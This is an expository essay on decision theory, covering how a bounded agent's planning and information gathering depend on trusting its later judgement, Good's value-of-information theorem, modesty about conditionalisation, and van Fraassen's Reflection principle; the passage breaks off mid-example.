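# Whether a bounded agent can justify planning and information gathering by trusting its future judgements

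## How planning and information gathering rely on later judgement

Planning and information gathering are done for the sake of later choices, whereas many standard problems in decision theory contain only one choice. For example, a blood test taken before choosing a treatment is only worth taking if the choice of treatment turns out reasonably well. Usually the person cannot say in advance what they will choose, because the choice depends on a result that has not arrived or on thinking that nobody has done yet.

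A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it cannot work out every consequence of what it believes. It ordinarily relies on its later self, which may have new information or have thought longer. The calculations in decision theory also rely on the agent's later judgement, though this is easy to miss.

### Solving the last choice first

A credence is a degree of belief in the form of a probability. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain thinks rain as likely as not. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, with the agent's credences as the weights. In the notation of Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, an action f has, under the credences p, the expected utility

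E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) · u(f(ω)),

where ω runs over the possible states of the world, f(ω) is the outcome of f in the state ω, and u gives its utility. An agent that maximises expected utility picks an action for which this sum is as large as any other's.

Neth uses a race between two horses, A and B, to illustrate a two-stage problem. A bettor can stay out or bet on either horse, gaining $1 if that horse wins and losing $2 if it doesn't. She thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected payoff of ½ × $1 − ½ × $2 = −$0.50, and staying out is best. But she could first hear a free, accurate weather report. She thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and gives A a ¾ chance of winning in rain and B a ¾ chance in sunshine.

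A decision tree lays this out as a branching diagram, with choice nodes for her decisions and chance nodes for events she doesn't control. The usual way to solve the tree is backward induction, which starts from the last choices and works towards the first. If the report is rain, the best bet is A, with an expected value of ¾ × $1 − ¼ × $2, or 25 cents. If it is sunshine, the best bet is B, also at 25 cents. Listening therefore has an expected value of 25 cents either way, and betting now has one of at most 0, so she should listen.

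Two quantities come out of this. The value of a state is the expected utility of being in a situation, given the choices the agent will make from there on; having heard "rain" is a state worth 25 cents. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding after an observation minus that of deciding now, here 25 cents minus 0. (The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative value in this sense, on an assumption about how the agent will update its credences.)

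The 25 cents for "rain" is the expected payoff of the best bet available at that point, so it is the value of being there only if she will then place that bet. A bettor who heard "rain" and backed B would face ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 2, an expected loss of $1.25. Computer science work on sequential decisions has separate symbols for the two quantities. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), for example, uses V^π(s) for the expected reward from a state s under a policy π, which is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and V*(s) for the expected reward under the best policy. Textbook backward induction uses V* at every later node, but if the agent's later self follows some other policy π, the expected reward is V^π.

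Philosophers describe the same gap by distinguishing naive from sophisticated choosers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, a naive chooser assumes she can follow any path through the decision tree and starts on the one that looks best now. A sophisticated chooser considers what she will be inclined to choose at later nodes and plans around that. Sophisticated choice is the better method, but it requires her to predict her own choices.

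### A door and two boxes

A smaller example isolates that input. An agent can take a sure prize worth 6 units of utility or go through a door. The door leads to two boxes, one holding 10 units and the other 0, and the agent must pick one. There is also a clue behind the door about which box is full, but the agent cannot see it from outside.

Let q be the agent's credence that its later self will pick the full box. The door is then worth q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q, so it beats the sure prize of 6 only when q exceeds 0.6. A naive chooser values the door at 10 because one of the branches behind it ends in 10, and so goes through. This assumes that q is 1 without considering how likely the later self is to pick that branch.

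An agent can also trust its future judgement too little. In *Boundedly rational backward induction*, the economist Shaowei Ke (2019) models a decision maker who sees a fixed number of stages ahead perfectly and, past that horizon, values a later choice at a kind of average of its options instead of at the best of them. On one of the two readings Ke offers, she knows the whole decision tree but cannot predict, or does not trust, what her future selves will do in it, so she treats their choices as random. If she has no perfect foresight and uses a plain average, she values the door at 5 and takes the 6. If she would in fact have picked the full box, she ends up with 4 less than if she had chosen the door.

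Something similar happens in one of Ke's decision trees, where the decision maker looks ahead to a choice between a sure 2 and a further choice among 0, 1.5 and 3. At first she values the further choice at 1.5, so she plans to take the 2. When she reaches that choice, she can see one stage deeper, values the further choice at 3, and changes her plan.

The threshold of 0.6 depends on the prizes. If the bad box carried a penalty of 20 instead of nothing, q would have to exceed 26/30, or about 0.87. Longer plans also require more reliable later judgement. Suppose the agent had to make ten choices in a row to get the 10, had an independent 0.95 chance of getting each one right, and would lose the 10 if it got any of them wrong. The door would then be worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 5.99, slightly less than the 6 the agent would pass up by choosing it.

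Long plans raise a further difficulty. In *Backward induction and beliefs about oneself*, Bacharach (1992) points out that to fold back a tree of several stages, an agent has to appeal to what she will later believe, to what she will later believe she will believe later still, and so on. People can follow such a series only so far. Bacharach concludes that the folding-back solution cannot be shown to be rational in the usual sense, even when the problem involves only one person.

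### Knowing which box, and knowing only that one will choose well

The agent could value the door at the full 10 for either of two reasons. It might know that the left box holds the 10 and that it will take the left box. Or it might have no idea which box is full and be sure only that its later judgement about this will be right.

The probability q that the agent will judge correctly is the sum of two parts: the probability that it judges "left" and the left box is full, and the probability that it judges "right" and the right box is full. The agent can assign 0.475 to each part, which makes q 0.95 and the door worth 9.5, while still thinking the two boxes equally likely to be full. If it had to choose a box before going in, it could expect only 5. The remaining 4.5 is the value of the information in the clue, and it comes entirely from the agent's confidence in a judgement whose content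 it does not yet know. The clue's value falls to zero as q falls to one half, however clearly the clue is written.

This kind of confidence is general trust, which means being confident that one's later judgements of some kind will be good, whatever they turn out to be. The trust may be limited to one kind of judgement, as when a chess player trusts her endgames but not her openings. The alternative is a case check, which means confirming that one particular judgement is good. For example, after concluding "left", the agent might reread the clue to verify that it points left. But the agent must choose between the door and the sure prize before it has made that judgement, so it can't yet do a case check.

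In principle, the agent could run the checks in advance, one for every clue it might find. This is a classic approach to decision theory. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) proposed treating a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy. His example is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. Savage makes the choice of what to have for breakfast if the egg is bad part of the same decision, so one option is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". An agent that treated the boxes this way would write down every possible clue and the right box for each before opening the door, so its later self would only have to look up the answer.

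For an ideal reasoner, the two grounds for the value 10 are therefore the same. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this in *Embedded Agency* using logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. For such an agent, knowing that its future actions will be rational is the same as knowing that it will follow one particular optimal policy, which it can predict in advance. Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot describe an agent that trusts its later self without knowing what that self will do.

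Bounded agents usually have to leave some decisions to later judgement. Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to ask anyone to settle on a policy for the whole of life, and added that people cannot fully plan even a picnic or a game of chess. Instead, they pick out a problem small enough to plan completely and leave the rest for later. He admitted that he had no criteria for choosing these small worlds, and suspected that the choice came down to judgement and experience.

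Part of the obstacle is that deliberation takes time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) note in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the deliberation's assumptions. Detailed plans for the distant future are often not worth the trouble. In their example, an agent decides to pick up a book on the way back from a lecture but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. She has judged the plan good without judging any particular way of completing it. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of a driver who plans a route through a new city but not every step.

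Thinking poses a different obstacle. To know now both what it will conclude after another hour of thought and that the conclusion will be sound, an agent would usually have to do the thinking first, which would leave nothing to plan for. Reasoning about a later or more capable agent whose particular actions one cannot predict is called Vingean reflection. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player that takes another minute over a move only because it expects its further thoughts to aim at winning, though it cannot know what those thoughts will be.

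### Later beliefs, later choices, later values

The single number q does not distinguish between several ways the later self could go wrong. Behind the door, it may misread the clue and believe the wrong box is full. It may read the clue correctly and still fail to act on it. Or it may have changed so much on the way in that it no longer wants what is in the full box.

The formal literature deals more with trust in later beliefs than with any other kind. Neth imagines a bettor at the racetrack who is offered an opinion on the horses by a charming stranger. Listening may not be harmless, because although she can ignore a useless opinion, she may wonder whether she will discount it as she should. The philosopher Aaron Bronfman describes an intuitive argument for deferring to one's future beliefs, which starts from the expectations that one will reason well and gain information over time. These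 expectations do not cover what one will do with those beliefs.

Planning depends on whether an agent can trust its later choices. Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, otherwise has strong reason to write a certain review, but he predicts that he will put it off and never write it. He need not be mistaken about anything. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, considers the opposite cases, in which people are certain that their resolve will hold. That certainty may be a crucial part of their reason for starting something hard, such as becoming a whistle-blower or adopting a child. Some philosophers hold that an agent cannot properly predict a choice and also regard it as its own to make. If they were right, the calculation 10q would be suspect from the start. Hieronymi replies that these are different questions, because an agent uses evidence to predict what it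 will do but decides whether to do it on the merits of the action. An agent can therefore confidently predict a choice and still have to make it, and the prediction need not get in the way when the time comes.

Errors in belief and in choice compound. Suppose the later self has a 0.75 chance of identifying the full box and, if it does, a 0.75 chance of taking it rather than delaying until both boxes are gone. Either probability alone would clear the 0.6 threshold, but together they make the door worth about 5.6, so the agent should take the sure prize.

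Even if a later self has true beliefs and acts firmly, it can ruin the plan if its values have changed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Ulysses wants to sail home past the sirens but predicts that once he has heard them, he will want to stay on their island for good. Staying would be a disaster by his present standards but the right choice by his later ones. Neth sets such cases aside by assuming that utilities stay fixed while credences change. Under this assumption, the standard calculation of the value of information takes trust in later values for granted.

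It remains unclear how much trust these calculations need and what could justify it. The threshold of 0.6 settles a single choice between a door and a prize, but it doesn't establish what an agent must think of its later judgements to rely on them across many decisions, or whether it needs to be nearly certain of them. There is also disagreement about what could justify the trust, including where the burden of proof lies. Bacharach would revise the notion of rational choice along the lines of reliabilism, the view that a belief amounts to knowledge when it comes from a reliable process. Hieronymi suspects that people need no evidence of their own reliability to move from reasons for acting to a view of what they will do. She suggests that they are entitled by default to rely on their own agency until something shows them wrong.

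## The value of free information and the assumption behind it

The bettor at the racetrack raised her expected payoff from 0 to 25 cents by listening to a weather report before she bet. Good's 1967 theorem generalises her case. By its own present estimate, an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse by making a free observation before it chooses, and it does better if the observation might give it good reason to change its choice.

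Good was answering a puzzle posed by the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse called Eclipse should use its probability of winning given everything they know, rather than its probability given only that the champion jockey is riding it. He was challenging the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, both probabilities are correct, each relative to its own evidence. Good answered that decisions based on the fuller evidence are better in expectation. He treated looking up what one already knows as another observation, which is worth making if it takes almost no effort.

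### The proof

Suppose an agent with credences p must choose one action from a finite set. Before choosing, it can observe which of several results is true. The results form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true, and the agent gives each a positive probability. Its credence in a claim A conditional on a result e is p(A | e) = p(A and e) / p(e). An agent conditionalises if, after learning e, it adopts the credences it previously held conditional on e. The bettor's credence that horse A will win, conditional on rain, is ¾. If she learns that it will rain and conditionalises, her credence that A will win becomes ¾.

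If the agent chooses now, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, so choosing now is worth max_f E_p(f), the highest value that any available action f achieves. Each action's expected utility is an average over the possible results:

E_p(f) = Σ_e p(e) · E_p(f | e)

Here E_p(f | e) is the expected utility of f under the credences conditional on e. Write g(f, e) for p(e) · E_p(f | e), which is the amount that result e contributes to the average. Choosing now is then worth

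max_f Σ_e g(f, e).

If the agent observes first, it will learn some e, conditionalise, and take the action that is best under its new credences. It expects to learn e with probability p(e), so observing first is worth

Σ_e p(e) · max_f E_p(f | e) = Σ_e max_f g(f, e).

The two values differ only in the order of summing and maximising. Let f* be an action that is best now. For every result e, max_f g(f, e) is at least g(f*, e), because f* is one of the actions over which the maximum runs. Adding these inequalities over all the results gives

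Σ_e max_f g(f, e) ≥ Σ_e g(f*, e) = max_f Σ_e g(f, e).

In words, the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if f* is among the best actions whatever the result, in which case the agent does not need the observation.

For the horse race, the values of g are as follows, in dollars:

| | Rain | Sunshine | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 1/8 | −5/8 | −1/2 |
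| Bet on B | −5/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best in column | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A bettor who chooses now must pick one row and accept both of its entries, and the best she can do is 0. If she listens first, she can bet on A in the rain column and on B in the sunshine column, which gives her ¼.

True information can sometimes lead to a worse outcome. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives an example in which someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, they expect 10 from going out, so they go. If it is windy, they get 6, whereas without the information they would have stayed in and got 8. But finding out whether it is raining still has an expected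 value of ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, which is more than the 8 they would get by staying in without finding out.

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the theorem also requires act-state independence, dynamic consistency and a technical condition on the agent's prior credences. Act-state independence means that the agent's choice neither affects nor gives evidence about which state of the world is actual. Dynamic consistency means, roughly, that the agent's later preferences fit its earlier plans. The observation must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, using it up.

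Good had several forerunners. Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a short manuscript published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He showed that the expected utility of the best available action, plotted against one's credence in an unknown proposition, forms a curve that bends upwards. New evidence will move the credence up or down, and because of the curve's shape, the average expected utility at the possible new credences is higher than at the present one. Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954. Good acknowledged earlier work by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), whose book on applied statistics covers the value of sampling.

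### Being certain that one will conditionalise

The assumption about later judgement enters the proof in the term max_f E_p(f | e). An agent that learns e will take whichever action is best by its later credences, but it must value that action now using its present credences conditional on e. The proof treats these two sets of credences as the same, so the action the later self takes is the one with the highest value. If the later credences might differ, the later self might take some other action, and the maximum would overstate what the agent should expect.

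Skyrms makes this assumption explicit. The agent must be a Bayesian and know that it will act as one, which means giving probability 1 to updating by conditionalisation and then choosing the action with the highest expected utility on its new credences. Skyrms describes a prisoner who believes that his captor, Khan, is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conditionalise on the opposite of whatever he observes. He also describes a compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the action with the lowest expected utility. At the racetrack, either of them would back horse B after hearing "rain", at an expected loss of $1.25.

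A common defence of free information is that an agent can always ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines this defence for agents that have a set of probability functions instead of one, and judge each policy by its lowest expected utility over the set. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on the signal, but not if it can choose a policy of ignoring the signal. However, an agent deciding whether to listen may have to let its later self decide whether to ignore what it hears, like the bettor with the charming stranger.

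Good showed in 1974 that his argument also fails when one person is deciding whether someone else should receive information before making a choice. An agent that is unsure how it will update is in much the same position towards its later self.

### The case for modesty

Neth calls an agent modest if it gives some positive probability to not updating by conditionalisation. An immodest agent is certain that it will conditionalise. Both terms describe the agent's beliefs about its own updating, so a modest agent may in fact conditionalise every time, and an immodest agent may fail to.

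Neth's case for modesty starts from the fact that an agent may fail to conditionalise. The conditional credence p(A | e) is a ratio of two present credences, and the axioms of probability do not guarantee that it will become the agent's new credence in A when the agent learns e. A stroke could prevent this, and nobody should be certain of never having one, so nobody should be certain of always conditionalising. Plenty of evidence also shows that people update badly. They neglect base rates and commit the gambler's fallacy, expecting a fair coin to land tails because it has just landed heads. Someone who learns about this research has some reason to suspect that they update badly too.

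Perhaps the most persuasive argument against immodesty is that an immodest agent that conditionalises could never learn to doubt its future updating. Suppose it finds out that it has just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. It ought to become less confident that it will update correctly. But if it started with a credence of 0 in failing to conditionalise, and it conditionalises on the news about the drug, that credence stays at 0.

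Even if rationality requires conditionalisation, Neth argues, it doesn't follow that a rational agent should be certain that it will conditionalise. The standard arguments establish at most that it should conditionalise, or should plan to. A runner can sensibly plan to finish a 10-kilometre race while thinking there is some chance of dropping out. A strict subjective Bayesian, who accepts no constraints on credences beyond the probability axioms, could reject Neth's arguments and remain certain of conditionalising, but the axioms don't require that certainty either. Bounded agents have a further reason not to be certain, because exact conditionalisation may take more computation than they can manage.

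### Scoring the later choice by present credences

To find out what information is worth to a modest agent, Neth separates the credences that select the later action from the credences that evaluate it. Let f_later be whatever action the agent will take after updating. It may be a different action in different states of the world, because the agent may learn different things or respond to them differently. The general value of information is

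E_p(f_later) − max_f E_p(f).

The agent's later credences determine f_later, and the agent evaluates f_later using its present credences p. Neth still assumes that the later self will maximise expected utility by its own judgement, so the formula doesn't cover failures like the compulsive loser's.

Neth applies this to Ann, who can bet on heads or tails on the second of two tosses of a fair coin, or not bet. A winning bet pays $1 and a losing one costs $2, so she now expects to lose $0.50 on either bet and would stay out. Before deciding, she can watch the first toss. If she conditionalises, watching it won't change her decision, because she thinks the tosses are independent. But she assigns probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 0.9 confident of tails next, and seeing tails would make her 0.9 confident of heads.

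With that credence she would value the bet at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, and would take it. By her present credences, the second toss is still equally likely to land either way and the bet is still worth −$0.50. Watching the first toss is therefore worth

ε × (−½) + (1 − ε) × 0 = −ε/2.

She should look away, even if she would in fact have updated perfectly.

If Ann's choices were scored by her later credences instead, watching would be worth 0.7ε, because her deluded later self expects to gain from its bet. Pettigrew discusses a definition of the value of information of this kind, which averages what the possible later selves expect from their own choices. It agrees with Good's definition when the agent is sure to conditionalise on a true member of a partition. But Pettigrew gives a case, using evidence that does not form a partition, in which every possible later self accepts a bet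 that looks favourable and then loses 6 units of utility for certain. Averaging the later selves' expectations makes that evidence look worth having. Pettigrew, like Neth, prefers to score the choices by the agent's prior credences.

The first toss is no use to Ann even if she updates well, so Neth adds a version in which the toss is informative. The coin now has an unknown bias. If Ann sees it land heads and conditionalises, her credence that it will land heads again will be ⅔, and likewise for tails. She can stay out, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss, none of these options has an expected value above $0. After heads, the small bet on heads is worth ⅔ × $1 − ⅓ × $1, or about 33 cents, and the large one is worth ⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $10, or −$2.

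This time, her worry is that she will be overconfident. With probability ε, she will give the first toss too much weight and make the large bet. (Neth has her become 0.9 confident of a repeat, but at exactly 0.9 both bets look worth 80 cents to her, so she would need to be slightly more confident than that to prefer the large one.) By her present credences, watching the first toss is worth

(1 − ε) × ⅓ + ε × (−2) = (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε.

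This equals ⅓ − (7/3)ε, the value of watching if she were certain to conditionalise, minus the probability of a mistake times its cost. The cost is 7/3 because the large bet is worth −2 and the small one ⅓. The total is zero when ε is 1/7, or about 14%. If Ann gives overconfidence a probability of 5%, watching is worth about 22 cents to her, so she should watch.

Neth thinks modesty explains why people avoid information in some familiar cases. In an example from *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (Neth 2023), a teacher prefers not to know whose paper he is marking, because a student's earlier top mark might sway him more than it should. A patient might decline a blood test for fear of treating a random fluctuation as a worrying trend. Neth does not claim to have ruled out other explanations for such cases, such as the fear of bad news. But the value of information can be negative here even for someone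 who doesn't mind bad news.

### Why high confidence does not restore the guarantee

If an agent is certain to conditionalise, the general value of information equals Good's, because the later self then takes an action that is best by the agent's present conditional credences. Neth proves this and two further theorems, which need an assumption called Evidential Independence. It requires that, given what the agent learns, how it updates is independent of which action would in fact be best. Under this assumption, the general value can be written as

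Σ_e p(e) Σ_f p(choose f | e) · E_p(f | e) − max_f E_p(f).

The inner sum is a weighted average of the values of the actions the agent might take after learning e. This average cannot exceed the highest of those values, so doubts about updating cannot raise the value of information above Good's figure.

Neth's other theorem is more damaging. It assumes Evidential Independence and a range of outcomes rich enough to build bets with. For any modest agent, the proof constructs a set of options for which free information has negative value to that agent.

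A modest agent gives positive probability to learning a result e and then having credence q in some claim A, where q differs from r, its present credence in A conditional on e. Suppose q is higher than r, and the agent can either decline or accept a bet that wins a if A is true and loses b if A is false. The bet is called off unless the result is e. Once e is known, the bet's expected value for someone with credence x in A is ax − b(1 − x), which is positive exactly when x is greater than b/(a + b). Suppose also that the stakes are set so that b/(a + b) lies between r and q.

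By the agent's present credences, the bet has a negative expected utility, so if the agent had to choose now it would stay out and get 0. If it learns e and its credence becomes q, it will accept. The value of the information is therefore

p(e) · p(accept | e) · [ar − b(1 − r)].

The two probabilities are positive and the term in brackets is negative, so the product is negative. If q is lower than r, a bet against A has the same effect.

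For example, let r be 0.70 and q be 0.72. A bet that wins 29 or loses 71 is worth −1 at a credence of 0.70 and +1 at 0.72. If the result e has a probability of ½, and the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of making this slight error after learning e, the information is worth −0.005.

Neth concludes that being very confident of conditionalising is not enough to rescue Good's theorem, and neither is a default entitlement to trust one's future rationality if it falls short of certainty. This is right about the theorem as a guarantee for every possible set of options, but it doesn't follow that modest agents should usually avoid information. The bet is harmful only if its break-even probability lies in the narrow gap between r and q. An ordinary decision would fall there only by chance, though an opponent who knew the agent's weaknesses could aim for it. The expected loss from accepting such a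 bet is also less than the total stake, a + b, times the error in the credence, q − r.

For a fixed set of options, the less an agent doubts that it will conditionalise, the less that doubt can reduce the value of information. Under Evidential Independence, an agent that assigns a probability of at most ε to not conditionalising loses at most ε times the largest gap in value between the best action and any other action it might take. If this maximum loss is less than what the information would be worth to an agent certain of conditionalising, the doubtful agent should still gather the information. So how much an agent needs to trust its updating depends on the stakes of the decision, as it did for the door and the two boxes.

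The result also weakens an argument for expected utility theory. Under some rival theories, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version, an agent should sometimes turn down free information, and critics have treated this as a serious defect. Neth points out that the same is true for modest agents under expected utility theory. If refusing free information is always irrational, expected utility theory has this defect too.

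### When departing from conditionalisation helps

Evidential Independence seems reasonable for Ann because she is as likely to commit the gambler's fallacy when the second toss will land heads as when it will land tails. Neth notes an exception in which Ann can see the future. She might then respond to heads on the first toss by becoming confident that the second will land tails, because she foresees it. If her only evidence is that the first toss landed heads, she has not conditionalised on it, and she will do better as a result.

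Her fair-coin bet can be reworked to cover both possibilities. Let w be Ann's present credence that her bet will win, given that she departs from conditionalisation and places one. Watching the first toss is then worth

ε × [w × 1 − (1 − w) × 2] = ε(3w − 2).

When her errors are unrelated to the outcome, w is ½ and watching is worth −ε/2, as before. If she is clairvoyant, w is 1 and watching is worth +ε. Watching breaks even when w is ⅔. Evidential Independence can also fail in the other direction. If someone who knows the outcome arranges what she sees to lead her to the losing side, w is 0 and watching is worth −2ε.

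There are more ordinary examples than clairvoyance. An experienced doctor may become confident of a diagnosis because of something in a patient's manner that she couldn't describe. Whether she has departed from conditionalisation depends on what counts as her evidence. Her new credence looks like a departure if her evidence is only the symptoms in her notes, but it may be exactly what she would get by conditionalising on everything she noticed.

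Thinking is a more important case for bounded agents. Good called credences that change through thought alone "dynamic probabilities". An agent might work on a mathematical problem for an hour and become nearly certain of an answer it had thought as likely as not, without observing anything new about the world. Conditionalising on its observations would not have produced this change, yet the change probably brings its credence closer to the truth. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds in such cases if the agent regards the coming change as a learning experience, meaning that its present credences satisfy a version of Reflection. The agent does not have to identify any proposition on which it will conditionalise.

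An agent may therefore be sure that it won't conditionalise and still have good reason to gather information or think for longer, provided it has some reason to expect its departures from conditionalisation to be well enough correlated with the truth. It can't get that reason from modesty or from a theorem about agents that conditionalise.

### Distrusting the source instead of oneself

Some apparent errors in updating might be sensible reactions to an unreliable source. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example of how true information can mislead someone who takes it at face value. A seller knows two facts that bear on an event with a prior probability of 0.1. The first fact alone would raise a buyer's credence to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. If the seller's reward depends on how valuable the buyer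 finds the information on reading it, the seller does better to reveal only the first fact. A buyer who understands this should raise their credence to less than 0.4, which might look like underreaction to an observer who considered only the revealed fact.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, develop a general model of this kind of distrust. A source tells an agent how likely each signal s is in each state of the world ω. Call these stated likelihoods σ(s | ω). The agent gives them a weight of τ, which measures its trust, and gives the remaining 1 − τ to some alternative account of where the signal came from, with likelihoods ρ(s | ω). It then applies Bayes' rule to the mixture

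τσ(s | ω) + (1 − τ)ρ(s | ω).

If a signal becomes rarer by the same factor in every state, a fully trusting Bayesian draws the same conclusion from it, because only the ratios between the likelihoods matter. Noor and Yang call this property Homogeneity. An agent with doubts may respond differently, since a signal that was very unlikely on the stated account is a reason to consider another account. Noor and Yang prove that an agent that satisfies their other axioms for Bayesian updating but not Homogeneity must update as though it were using a mixture of this form.

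Their example is a text message, apparently from a sibling, asking for money. Suppose the agent's prior credence that the sibling needs help is 0.4, and that a sibling who often texts would send such a message with probability 0.9 if in need and 0.1 if not. The agent also gives a 1% weight to a scammer, who would send the message whether or not the sibling is in need. When the message arrives, the agent's credence that the sibling is in need rises to about 0.85. Now suppose the sibling hardly ever texts, so that both likelihoods are 0.0003 times as large. Their ratio is still nine to one, but a scammer is now a much more likely source of the message than the sibling, so the agent's credence rises only to about 0.41. If lending is worth 1 when the sibling is in need and −1 otherwise, the agent should lend in the first situation and not in the second.

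This model can produce several well-known biases. If the alternative account makes the signal uninformative, the agent will underreact, which is a common finding in experiments. If the alternative is merely less accurate than the stated account, agents with strong opinions will tend to have them confirmed. Noor and Yang imagine a student who is confident that her research is good and receives unfavourable feedback from her advisor. The feedback makes her doubt the advisor's accuracy, so she discounts it. The mechanism also has some experimental support. Noor and Yang cite Saeed (2026), who found that people updated less on average when a signal was rarer in both states, even though the likelihood ratio was the same.

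This reply removes some of the grounds for modesty. An agent's present conditional credences already reflect any distrust it has of a source. If the agent later discounts the source's report by the amount those credences imply, it is conditionalising on having received the report, and Good's theorem applies. People who read about biases in the laboratory should therefore be slower to conclude that they themselves are bad at updating, because some of the subjects may have reasonably doubted what the experimenters told them.

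Ann's cases are harder to explain away. She watches the coin herself, so she has no informant to distrust, and the tosses of the fair coin are already independent according to her present credences. Her overconfidence about the biased coin is an overreaction, which the model can only partly accommodate. Noor and Yang prove that a fixed alternative account can make an agent overreact to surprising signals from some sources, but not from every source it might face.

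The reply also depends on the present self sharing the later self's suspicions. Suppose an agent now trusts a source completely but expects that an unwelcome report will make it suspect the source of lying. The later self may consider its suspicion rational, and may be applying Bayes' rule correctly to its own view of the source. By the agent's present credences, the suspicion is still a mistake, and any choice based on it counts against listening. Neth's harmful bets require only that the agent's present credences conditional on a report differ from those it might have after hearing it, whether or not the later credences are irrational.

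## Matching present belief to expected future belief

Neth's harmful bets exploit a mismatch between an agent's present conditional credences and its later ones. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle against mismatches of this kind, in a paper called *Belief and the Will*. Write p(A) for an agent's present credence in a claim A, and p₁(A) for its credence in A at some later time. Van Fraassen's principle, Reflection, requires that

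p(A | p₁(A) = r) = r

for every value r to which the agent gives some chance of being its later credence. For example, on the supposition that tomorrow she will be 25% confident of rain, a person should now be 25% confident of rain.

The principle expresses general trust because it covers every value of r. The agent outside the door can use it without knowing what the clue is. If the agent expects the clue to leave it 95% confident of one box or the other, and expects to take that box, then by Reflection it should now assign a probability of 0.95 to success, which is the probability that made the door worth 9.5.

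### Matching on average

Averaging both sides of Reflection over the possible values of r gives a weaker requirement, that present credence equal expected future credence:

p(A) = Σ_r r · p(p₁(A) = r).

Matching present credence to expected future credence is a much weaker condition than Reflection, as the case of Ann, who may commit the gambler's fallacy, shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she will commit it. Then there is a 0.2 chance that she will see the fair coin land tails and become 0.9 confident of heads on the second toss, and a 0.2 chance that she will see heads and drop to 0.1. Otherwise she will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, which matches her present credence. But she violates Reflection, because supposing that she will be 0.9 confident of heads, she still thinks heads is only 0.5 likely. Her two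 possible errors cancel in the average, but either one would lead her to make a bad bet.

*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) gives a still weaker version, which requires only that a present opinion lie within the range of opinions the agent might later come to have. In its example, a weather forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the figure overnight. Someone studies the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in. The evening forecast should normally be the best available estimate of the morning one, but 50% lies outside the range of possible morning figures. Ann passes this test too, since 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

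### What certainty of conditionalising implies

A patient thinks that a blood test has a 40% chance of coming back positive. Her credence that she has an infection is 0.6 conditional on a positive result and 0.1 conditional on a negative one, so her present credence is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.30. If she is certain that she will conditionalise, she gives a 40% chance to having a later credence of 0.6 and a 60% chance to having one of 0.1. Her expected later credence is therefore the same sum, 0.30. In general,

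Σ_e p(e) · p(A | e) = Σ_e p(A and e) = p(A).

The left-hand side is the expected later credence only if the agent is certain that it will learn whichever result is true and then adopt p(A | e).

The same certainty implies the full Reflection principle. Given that the agent will get one of the results after which its credence in A would be r, its present credence in A is a weighted average of the values p(A | e) for those results. Each value is r, so the average is r. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) calls this Qualified Reflection, the principle that an agent should satisfy Reflection if it is certain that it will conditionalise and that its evidence will be true. The proof also assumes that the possible evidence forms a partition and that the agent knows its own present credences exactly.

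### A guaranteed loss of eight dollars

Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection without the proviso. He argued that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. This Dutch book is diachronic because the bookie offers the bets at different times. David Lewis had already constructed a diachronic Dutch book against agents who don't conditionalise.

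With stakes of around $100, the argument runs as follows for Ann. Before the first toss, the bookie offers her two bets:

- She wins $50 if the second toss lands tails and loses $50 if it lands heads, but the bet lapses unless her credence in heads rises to 0.9 in the meantime.
- She wins $32 if her credence rises to 0.9 and loses $8 if it doesn't.

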